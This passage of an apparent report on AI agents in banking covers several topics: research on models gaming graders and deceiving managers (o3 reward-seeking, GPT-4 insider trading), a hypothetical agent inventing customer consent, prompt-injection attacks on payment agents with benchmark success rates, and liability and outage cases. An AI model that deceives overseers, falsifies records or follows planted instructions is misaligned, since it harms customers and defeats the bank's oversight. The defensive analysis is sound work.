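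Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

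| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern, because their supposed preference was reversed too. The late version followed the grader, much more strongly than the earlier one did. OpenAI did not release these versions, so the percentages do not describe a product a bank could buy, but they do show that a model can pursue a score at the expense of honesty without any fear of being fired.

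This difference affects the remedy. Wells Fargo removed the main source of pressure when it abolished its product sales targets in October 2016. A bank that buys an agent cannot undo the agent's training, but it can avoid impossible targets, give the agent an acceptable way to report that it could not finish, and choose its model carefully. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But a bank cannot assume that every model from the same supplier is safe, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

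### What this means for agents in banks

An older test used a financial setting. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company that needed better results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, and the scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 often traded on the tip anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager. It is far behind today's models, and the researchers designed the scenario to tempt it, but a false explanation to a manager is closer to a bank's problem than a programming trick is.

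A bank can't use these experiments to estimate how often its own agents will cheat. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most work in a bank can be done honestly, so cheating should be much rarer there.

The risk is greatest where an agent cannot finish some of the work. Suppose an agent matches incoming payments to invoices, and the bank judges it by how many payments remain unmatched. Some payments have no invoice. An honest agent would leave these open and say so, but a dishonest one could improve its score by assigning them to any customer with a similar name.

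A bank could measure this by adding a few payments that it knows have no match and counting how many the agent leaves open. It should run the test twice, first with the agent working alone and then with the agent able to see a record of earlier cases. Vaid's results suggest that an agent could pass the first test and fail the second. The bank should also mark a case as "accepted" only after the case passes a check the agent cannot see.

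### Can an agent commit internal fraud?

Suppose an AI agent must record a customer's consent before it opens an account. It cannot reach the customer, so it writes "consent given by phone" and opens the account anyway. The bank later pays compensation and must classify the loss by event type.

If an employee had done this, *internal fraud* would be a natural category for the loss. Basel's definition covers acts meant to defraud, steal or evade the law or company policy that involve at least one internal party. One argument for using it here is consistency. If agents take over the work and the bank records the same false entries under another category, internal fraud will appear to fall although nothing has improved. The o3 results also somewhat support the idea that a model can act for a purpose, since o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

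But an agent is not clearly a "party", and its intention would be hard to establish, since its explanation may be as unreliable as the one Replit's agent gave. Readers of the statistics would also take a rise in internal fraud to mean dishonest staff, and might respond with background checks, which would not fix the agent.

The bank could instead classify the false entry as an *execution* error. This category does not require intent, and Basel's examples include incorrect client records. But it would group an invented consent with typing mistakes, and the invented consent is likely to stay in the records longer because it looks like what the checker expects.

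*System failure* is the weakest choice because the agent, although it is software, stayed online and disrupted nothing. A bank that used this type might spend money making its systems more reliable when it needed better checks on what those systems record.

This example best fits the type *clients, products and business practices*, because the bank failed in a duty to its customer. That type would not fit if the agent had falsified an internal record and harmed no client.

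The choice could change a bank's statistics considerably. In the invented example below, an agent makes 40 false entries in a year, each costing the bank €50,000.

| Event type the bank chooses | Events without the agent | Events with the agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 20 | 60 | 200% |
| Execution | 400 | 440 | 10% |
| System failure | 30 | 70 | 133% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 100 | 140 | 40% |

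The same 40 entries would look like a crisis if the bank recorded them under internal fraud, but might go unnoticed under execution. If the bank grouped them as one €2 million event, the event count would hardly change in any category.

Large settlements can be hard to classify even when people are responsible. Wells Fargo's employees deliberately forged records, which suggests internal fraud, but Basel lists aggressive selling under clients, products and business practices. In the US loss data for 2010 to 2018, an extra $3 billion would add about 2% to the clients, products and business practices total, but more than 13% to the combined total for the five smaller types, which include internal fraud.

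Under the current wording, a bank would do best to file an agent's false entry under the clients category if it harmed a customer and under the execution category if it did not. Whether the entry counts as internal fraud should depend on what people at the bank intended. If a manager learns that an agent is making up customers' consent and leaves it running because the sales figures look good, that manager is an insider with intent, whatever the agent's state of mind.

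## The Bangladesh Bank theft and fraud through agents that hold valid credentials

In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, by sending payment orders from its own computers. They got away with $81 million. The orders carried valid credentials, so the bank that received them treated them as genuine.

The thieves had to break into a network to do this. With an AI agent, an outsider may only need to put the right text where the agent will read it, because the agent already has access. Customers' own agents create a related problem, because they log in with the customers' passwords.

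### What happened in February 2016

Bangladesh Bank kept part of its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. According to a criminal complaint the US Justice Department published in 2018, North Korean hackers got into Bangladesh Bank's network by sending its employees emails that seemed to come from a job applicant. They were inside the network for most of a year before they used the bank's SWIFT terminals.

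The thieves sent 35 orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, New York's is Saturday and Sunday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where the thieves had accounts ready. Their malware disabled the printer that kept a paper record of SWIFT messages. Staff noticed on Friday that it had stopped, but assumed it was an ordinary fault. When they got it working on Saturday, they found queries from New York about the orders, but nobody in New York was at work to respond to them.

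| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Fed held them back | 30 | $850 million |
| A bank on the route to Sri Lanka queried the payment | 1 | $20 million |
| The money reached accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |

Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC, the Philippine bank that received the $81 million, to stop the payments. An RCBC branch still released most of the money on Tuesday 9 February. Much of it went through casinos, and Bangladesh Bank got back only about $15 million that year.

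Luck played a large part in stopping the rest. The $20 million was meant for a "foundation" in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had written "fandation", and Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked about the spelling. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and staff in New York looked at the orders more closely because "Jupiter" matched the name of an unrelated shipping company on a US sanctions list.

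An earlier check had only delayed the theft. Reuters reported in 2016 that the New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked details of the intermediary banks. The thieves added the details and resent the orders the same day.

### What a valid credential proves

The New York Fed said afterwards that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders. This was true, but SWIFT could confirm only that a message came from Bangladesh Bank's terminal under a valid login, not that anyone at the bank wanted the payment. The orders were correctly formatted by the second attempt and the account held enough money, so there was no reason for the automatic checks to reject them.

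The content of the orders was much more suspicious. According to Reuters, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none had been to an individual. It then appeared to send 35 in one night, including several to individuals. A rule that held any sudden burst of orders to new recipients would probably have stopped the whole theft without relying on a misspelling or a street name.

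A bank should apply the same kind of rule to its own agents. If an agent that normally pays 20 known suppliers a day tries to pay 300 new ones, the bank should hold the payments even though the agent's credentials are valid. The rule would work whether a criminal had stolen the credentials, the agent had made a mistake, or somebody had tricked the agent.

Bangladesh Bank could shut the thieves out by replacing its credentials and cleaning its computers. But if a planted instruction misleads an agent, new credentials won't help, because the agent will use them the next time it reads similar text. The thieves also deleted evidence from Bangladesh Bank's systems, but a bank that uses an agent can log every document the agent reads before it pays and keep that log out of the agent's reach. Investigators could then find the text responsible and search for it elsewhere.

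### How text can redirect an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and any documents in one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat documents as information, but that training only makes the right response more likely. A conventional payment program does not have this weakness because it reads only an amount and an account number from fixed fields.

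An agent is more dangerous if it both reads outside emails and makes payments, because a stranger could email it an instruction to send the bank's money. If the agent reads outside emails but cannot make payments, a planted instruction might produce a misleading summary. An outsider has no easy way to reach an agent that makes payments but reads only the bank's own records.

A bank can separate reading invoices from paying them. A model reads the invoice and fills in a form with an amount, an invoice number and a supplier. An ordinary program then checks the form against an approved order and pays the account the bank already has on file for that supplier. A hidden instruction in the invoice can still corrupt the form, but it cannot add a new recipient.

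This separation will not stop every fraud. Criminals have long sent companies false invoices with new bank details, and people pay them. If the bank lets its agent update suppliers' account numbers from an email, the separation achieves little. Changes to payment details need a check outside the email, such as a call to a number the bank already has.

### How often the attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was an early test that included banking. Its 629 security tests placed agents in simulated offices, and 144 of those tests involved a bank account, with tasks such as paying a bill. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than a quarter of cases, and in 8% when a separate program checked for injected instructions. The models tested are now far out of date, but many later studies use the same tasks.

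The low figures partly reflected weak attacks. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, reported testing new attacks it had written for *AgentDojo* on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. A defence that stops most known attacks may therefore stop far fewer of the new ones a determined criminal would write.

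Public competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition that tested 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios, some involving illicit financial actions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make the agents break rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

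*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) described a later competition with 13 models and 272,000 attempts. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference is large enough that a bank's choice of model matters. Developers have since released newer models, which may resist better.

Even the lowest of these rates would be uncomfortable for a bank. If a criminal sends 1,000 planted instructions and each has a 0.5% chance of working, five will work on average, and the chance that at least one works is more than 99% if the attempts are independent. In practice they would not be independent, because text that works once will often work again on the same model. A criminal could therefore use it against every bank and customer with that agent.

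These percentages are not fraud rates, because participants in a competition can try repeatedly at no risk, while a bank can block a sender after a few suspicious emails. They also don't measure how much money the bank would lose from each success. If the bank caps each payment to a new recipient at €1,000, the five successes cost it at most €5,000.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

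Building the defence into the agent's design looks more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans the task from the user's request without seeing any outside text, and a second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. The system also tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send money to an account number that appeared only in an email. CaMeL completed 77% of *AgentDojo*'s tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them.

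For payments, losing seven percentage points of useful work seems acceptable, since a person can handle the tasks the agent can't complete. But the guarantees are only as good as the bank's rules. If a customer asks the agent to "pay the attached bill", the account number has to come from the bill, and a rule strict enough to stop a forged bill would also block many honest payments.

### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

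A bank can redesign its own agents but not its customers'. In October 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that large US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Some of the agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

Most of that account came from people Mills did not name. They said some agents had contacted call centres, many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents. On the record, a Chase spokesperson said only that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

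CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported the story the next day, but it drew on the Axios report and an interview with Mills, so it is not independent confirmation. Mills told CBS News that in many cases customers had given an agent their login. These agents were "unauthorised" because they broke the bank's terms, although their users had usually given them access.

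The claim that some agents went beyond their instructions is harder to assess. A bank can see that an agent moved $2,000 to savings, but not what the customer told it to do. The customer might have asked for that transfer, or might have asked only for a better rate and been surprised by the result. The agent could also have misunderstood the customer or followed text planted on a website, or someone with a stolen password could have been using an agent. To distinguish these cases, the bank would need the customer's conversation with the agent, which it normally does not have.

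In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems could tell them apart from him. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant said a bank needs to confirm that the right person is involved, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what it did. The Bangladesh Bank theft showed that a correct password alone confirms none of these.

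Separate credentials for agents would help with the first three, because the bank could see which agent was acting, limit it to certain payments and cancel its access without locking out the customer. According to Mills, most banks already allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. American Banker reported that the broker Robinhood goes further by letting agents trade from a separate account with hard spending limits and a button to shut the agent off. Robinhood's users still bear the risk of what the agent orders.

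### Banks tell customers that they may be liable

The new terms that make US customers liable for outside agents differ from bank to bank. *Bankerna*, an article by Colliander (2026) for the Swedish news site Realtid, described several that banks had announced by late November. JPMorgan Chase's terms, revised on 27 October, made customers who gave an outside AI access responsible for all losses, even from actions they did not intend. Citi's terms held customers liable even if someone hacked the AI tool or it leaked their login, but did not cover Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens took similar positions.

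Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, says only that the bank "may" treat requests this way.

The bank already had a similar rule for people. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), a customer who appointed someone to use their account was responsible for that person's transactions, including unintended ones, until the bank had been told to stop and had a reasonable chance to act. But each of those people had their own username and password, so the bank could see who had made a payment and close that person's access. It cannot do this when an agent uses the customer's login.

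Colliander reported that customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time and keep proof that they did. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that a customer can withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot see it. The customer, however, may have no useful record beyond a changed setting. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

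Banks have commercial as well as security reasons to block outside agents. An agent that keeps moving savings to the highest rate would make banks' low-interest deposits more expensive. The security concerns may still be valid, but the commercial motive is a reason not to treat a ban as evidence of how many losses agents have caused.

### The US test of an unauthorised transfer

Terms like these apply only as far as the law allows, as Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge in theirs. Regulation E contains the main US rules for electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. If a thief uses a stolen card, a customer who reports the theft within two business days usually loses no more than $50, and the bank bears the rest.

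The definition excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even if the person exceeds their authority. If you give your brother your card to take out $100 and he takes $1,000, you bear the loss.

Colliander reported that neither regulators nor courts had yet decided whether the exception covers an AI agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment using the agent as a tool, or that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent, which is a "person". Under either argument, the customer would bear the loss when the agent makes an ordinary mistake.

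The dispute is more evenly balanced when a criminal plants the instruction the agent follows. The customer can say that the criminal started the transfer, never had permission, and took all the money. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it to make the transfer. The bank can reply that this criminal never had the password, and that the customer chose the agent that made the payment.

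The table applies this reasoning to a $5,000 payment from a consumer's account, reported promptly.

| What happened | Likely result | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen card | Unauthorised | $4,950 |
| The customer's agent misread a name and paid the wrong person | Probably authorised | Nothing |
| The agent paid after the customer had told the bank to cut it off | Probably unauthorised | About $5,000 |
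| A criminal's planted text made the agent pay | Disputed | Nothing, or about $5,000 |

The statute behind Regulation E voids any agreement to waive these protections and puts the burden on the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised. Wells Fargo's demand for proof could therefore be challenged in court. Lawyers expect such disputes, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining banks' liability policies for agents.

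The AI supplier could also pay for the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that a New York enforcement attorney favoured this where software exceeds its instructions. Suppliers, unlike banks, can improve their agents, so making them pay could do the most to prevent losses. But a supplier would need to know what the customer had asked for, and might argue that the agent followed its instructions.

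If a US bank and a business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound by a payment even if nobody there approved it. A company whose agent passes the agreed checks could therefore bear a loss that a consumer would not.

### The UK rules on authorised payment fraud

Since October 2024, Payment Systems Regulator rules have required British banks to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

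These rules seem more generous to someone whose agent pays a criminal, but they require the criminal to have deceived the customer. If a false invoice fools the agent and the customer never sees it, the bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. The customer could reply that the agent was acting for them, so deceiving the agent counts as deceiving them. The bank might also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving an agent free access to the account.

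The scheme does not cover honest mistakes, because they involve no fraud. If the agent pays the wrong person by mistake, the bank must make a reasonable effort to recover the money but does not have to replace it. If the customer never agreed to the payment, separate rules on unauthorised payments normally require the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day. That outcome also depends on whether permission to use the account counts as consent to each payment the agent makes.

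### Why liability decides what the loss record shows

A bank records a loss only if it bears one. Suppose criminals plant the same text on a shopping website, and agents acting for 2,000 customers of one US bank each send them $5,000. The customers and the bank together lose $10 million in every row below.

| Who bears the loss | How the bank treats the payments | What enters its loss data |
|---|---|---|
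| The customers | It refuses every claim | Nothing |
| The bank, apart from $50 per customer | As 2,000 separate events | Nothing, because each is below €20,000 |
| The bank, apart from $50 per customer | As one event with a common cause | One external fraud event of $9.9 million |

Under the UK rules, a reimbursed loss would be split equally between two banks' records. Each half of a typical payment would fall below the threshold unless the banks grouped it with others.

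Recorded fraud losses can therefore change when liability changes, even if the amount of fraud does not. If US banks enforce their new terms, their external fraud losses may fall while customers lose more to misled agents. If a court rules for the customers, recorded losses could jump even in a year when the agents had improved. The external fraud losses that McLemore and Mihov associated with AI investment also include only what banks paid.

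Victims' reports can fill part of the gap. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* cites FBI figures showing that Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 and lost $893 million to AI-driven scams. The true total is probably higher, because many victims do not know that a criminal used AI. But the figures mostly cover criminals who use AI to deceive people, and do not measure how much money customers' own agents sent to the wrong place.

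Banks could collect that information from the claims they refuse. For each one, a bank would record the amount, whether an agent made the payment, and whether the cause was a mistake or planted text. It could then spot 2,000 similar claims within days and warn other customers, even if it owed none of the claimants a refund.

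## TSB, 2018: a failed system migration and dependence on suppliers

In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform over a single weekend. In the following days many of them could not log in, make payments or get through by phone. The system itself had failed, unlike at Bangladesh Bank, where thieves misused a payment system that worked. The failure cost TSB about £330 million, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

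A supplier built and ran the platform, so TSB relied on that supplier to repair it. Banks that use AI agents often depend on suppliers in a similar way, because few build their own language models.

### One weekend and no way back

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new platform with the help of 85 other companies.

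TSB missed its first target date, November 2017. According to the FCA, TSB announced a new target, the first quarter of 2018, before it had finished its new plan. It soon fell behind that plan too, and ran tests in parallel that it had meant to run one after another.

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and card payments, but left most of its systems and customer data for the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The PRA noted that no major British bank had tried a migration of this scale and complexity before, and that TSB could not go back to Lloyds' platform afterwards.

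The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB commissioned to review the migration, found that the bank had not properly considered the risks of a single move, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. The firm accepted that a single move is the fastest, cheapest and simplest option. IBM, which TSB brought in to help with repairs, described a safer approach used by another bank. That bank had rehearsed and reversed several migrations, then opened the new platform to staff and selected customers first.

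### What the tests missed

The new platform ran in two data centres that shared the work, so that one could continue if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together. A few weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. TSB's technology staff had considered the risk that a full test would disrupt services already running, but not the risk of skipping it. The PRA found that they made the decision informally, did not document it and did not refer it to anyone more senior.

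The two data centres were supposed to be identical, but differences in their settings caused some of the failures in online and mobile banking. The FCA concluded that the full test would probably have revealed the problem.

The other trials were too small to make up for this. TSB's pilot involved just over 1,600 employees, or about one for every 3,250 customers. A pilot of that size can show that a payment works, but not that the platform will keep working when hundreds of thousands of people log in on the same morning.

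TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review. It cited nine successful rehearsals and early moves, as well as assurances from executives and suppliers, and blamed much of the disruption on the mismatched data centres (TSB, 2019). The rehearsals and assurances help explain why the directors approved the move, but the board's response doesn't answer the criticism of the testing, because a full test would probably have exposed the mismatch.

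### Disruption that lasted until December

The data was transferred intact, but customers had trouble accessing it. On Monday 23 April, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Among customers who logged in, 59% of attempted payments through internet banking failed, as did 48% of those through the mobile app.

Customers phoned the bank instead. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but a configuration fault left it with only about a quarter of its planned line capacity. Callers who reached the queue waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where staff could not reliably check cards, read cheques or print withdrawal slips.

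Online services improved considerably within a week, but long phone waits continued into June, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. Its written plans for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours. Criminals exploited the confusion, and fraud attacks on customers peaked at 70 times their normal level, according to Computer Weekly.

TSB (2019) broke down the cost in its results for 2018:

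| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensating customers and correcting their accounts | £125.2 million |
| Extra staff and advisers to repair the systems | £122.4 million |
| Fraud and operational losses | £49.1 million |
| Lost income, mainly from waived fees | £33.5 million |
| Total | £330.2 million |

In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

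TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS. If it left the lost income out of its loss data and included the fines, its gross loss would be about £345 million and its net loss about £192 million. But Sabadell owned both companies, so the payment would only move money within the group, and the group's loss would still be about £345 million. About 80,000 customers switched their accounts away from TSB in 2018, about 30,000 more than in 2017, and the loss data would leave out that lost business too.

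### Relying on a supplier's assurances

In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the migration, £81,620. He was responsible for overseeing SABIS and had previously run its Spanish arm.

Seventeen days before the new platform went live, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter referred to similar confirmations from SABIS's most important subcontractors. Some of these confirmations described what the companies expected to do rather than what they had done, and most listed unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter, but he did not attach it. The PRA found that he had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' claims.

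A bank that buys an AI agent may depend on a similar chain of assurances. The seller may use a second company's model, which runs on a third company's servers. The seller's assurance that it tested the agent thoroughly is then of little use unless the bank knows which version the seller tested, on what tasks, and how often the agent failed. The bank also needs to test the agent on the bank's own work, with the same model and settings it will use for customers.

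### CrowdStrike and a fault at many firms at once

TSB's failure affected one bank, but a supplier's failure can disrupt many firms at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers running Microsoft Windows, affecting 8.5 million devices, according to BCI's *Crisis plans against third-parties* (2024).

British financial firms coped fairly well with the outage. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* described varying effects on firms but "minimal consumer harm". Firms that had already mapped their important services and the systems behind them could decide what to restore first. Some affected firms provided services to others, which spread the disruption. The FCA advised firms to test updates and consider releasing them in phases, so that a faulty update would reach only some users before anyone noticed.

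A bank can apply the same advice to an agent by giving a new model 1% of the work, then 10%, then all of it, but only if the bank controls when the model changes.

### When the model is unavailable

Most agents reach their model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. If the API fails, the agent stops. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) recorded a 35-minute outage on 4 February that affected its API as well as its chatbot. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) reported another on 2 March, which lasted more than three and a half hours from first notice to fix and during which some API functions failed.

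These outages were far shorter than TSB's disruption. A bank can usually match invoices a few hours late at little cost, but it may owe compensation if it misses a deadline for a house purchase.

An outage can also interrupt a task halfway through. Suppose an agent sends a payment and loses its connection before recording the payment. When the connection returns, the agent may send it again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject duplicates. This works even if the agent has no record of the first payment.

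### When the supplier changes or retires a model

A change to the model can be harder to notice than an outage because the agent keeps working. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days and acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for this behaviour before release. A customer-service agent with the same fault might agree with a customer who wrongly disputes a fee.

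Banks can often ask for a fixed version of a model, which the supplier promises not to update. This helps, but the system around the model can still change. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The fault resembles TSB's because the quality of the service depended on which server handled the request.

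Providers also withdraw fixed model versions. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would remove the model from the API, and did so in July. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 after about six months' notice. Lloyds, by comparison, had agreed to let TSB use its platform for up to ten years.

The replacement model will usually be better, but it can still make a bank's process worse. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong, all involving foreign-currency invoices. The bank knows this and sends those invoices to staff, so none of the errors reach the ledger. The new model gets 10 cases wrong, but 8 of them involve other invoices. If the bank keeps its old checks, the number of errors that reach the ledger rises from none to 8 per 1,000 cases.

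A bank therefore needs to find out where the new model fails as well as how often. It can run both models on the same cases for a few weeks and have staff examine the cases where the outputs differ. A notice period of two or three months could be barely enough for a bank that has to do this for dozens of agents.

### When many banks use the same few models

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2024 that dependence on a small number of AI suppliers could threaten financial stability. A survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA the same year found that the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers for 73% of the cloud suppliers named. About a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers.

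These figures are an imperfect guide to agents because the survey is now two years old and covered all kinds of AI, including older models that banks run themselves. It also counted how often firms named a supplier rather than how much work the supplier's models did. Two agents from different sellers may run on the same model, so a bank can depend on a model company without naming it.

An individual bank's records would look the same whether or not other banks relied on the same supplier. Suppose ten banks each lose their agents on 1% of working days, or two to three days a year. If they use unrelated suppliers, two or more of them will be without agents on the same day only about once a year, and all ten almost never. If they share one supplier, all ten will lose their agents together on two to three days a year.

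Shared models can also lead banks to make the same mistake. If one model misapplies a new sanctions rule, every bank that relies on it may wrongly release the same kinds of payment. A shared error is less obvious than an outage and could persist, because banks that compare their results would find them similar.

### How operational losses can spread to other banks

*Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that banks' operational losses increase systemic risk, the risk to the financial system as a whole. Economists have usually treated these losses as a problem for the individual bank. The study covers 290,872 losses of at least $20,000 at 26 large US bank holding companies between 2002 and 2016. It combines three measures of systemic risk, which draw on share prices and estimate, for example, how much extra capital a bank would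 need in a crisis.

A bank contributed more to systemic risk when its operational losses were higher. Tail losses accounted for most of the effect. An event in the most severe 1% was associated with an increase of about two standard deviations in the bank's contribution, while smaller losses had no clear effect. The link was stronger at the largest and most connected banks, at banks closer to failure, and during financial crises.

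Berger and colleagues described two ways a large loss can do harm. It directly reduces the bank's own market value, because the bank loses money, customers leave and investors sell. It can also spill over to other banks, because some have lent to the bank or depend on it for payments, and because investors may fear that banks with similar systems or practices have the same undiscovered fault. Their results were consistent with both, although competitors can also gain when customers leave the troubled bank.

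A crisis could cause operational losses as well as result from them, so the researchers ran further tests to separate the two effects. The results support their interpretation but cannot rule out every other cause. For example, one test used losses at other banks to predict a bank's own losses, but the losses at other banks could affect systemic risk directly.

The results offer only limited support for worries about AI outages. Losses from internal fraud, client matters and execution errors were linked to systemic risk, but losses from business disruption and system failures were not. Disruption and system-failure losses may have been too small to have a measurable effect, since the five smallest event types together made up only 8% of the money lost. The study period also ended before TSB's migration and before ORX recorded a sharp rise in the severity of technology failures. One spillover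 channel described in the paper is investors suspecting that one bank's loss will recur at others, and they would have good reason to suspect this if banks shared a faulty model.

### Can staff take over?

Banks' continuity plans often say that employees will do the work by hand if a system fails. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* (Galletti and Goldman, MIT) questions whether banks still have enough people with the right skills to do this at scale. It also points out that a bank may have to suspend a system that is still running because the bank no longer trusts the results.

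Suppose a bank's agent handles 10,000 cases a day, each of which would take a person 12 minutes. Doing all the work by hand would take about 270 full-time employees. If the bank has kept 40, they can handle 1,500 cases a day, or 15% of the total.

That may be enough for a short outage. If the employees handle the urgent cases first, the other 8,500 can wait a day, and an agent that can do 12,000 cases a day will clear the backlog in just over four days. It would not be enough for a month-long outage. The 40 employees would also need regular practice on ordinary cases to keep their skills.

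When TSB's platform failed, its thousands of staff could not do the platform's work themselves, partly because their own tools ran on it. A bank that deploys an AI agent should therefore check that employees can see customers' records and make payments without the agent or any other system the agent's supplier runs.

### Keeping other models in reserve

A reasonable reply is that a bank can fall back on another model instead of on people, by keeping contracts with several suppliers and holding older versions in reserve. Replacing a model is much easier than replacing a bank's core platform because the customers' data can stay where it is. TSB had no comparable fallback once it had left Lloyds.

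Each kind of reserve protects against a different failure. An older version from the same supplier helps if an update goes wrong, but probably not if the supplier's servers are down, and only until the supplier retires it. A second supplier helps with an ordinary outage. A model that the bank runs on its own computers protects against both supplier outages and retirements, but the bank has to keep those computers running and may have to accept a weaker model. None of these reserves is certain to prevent shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

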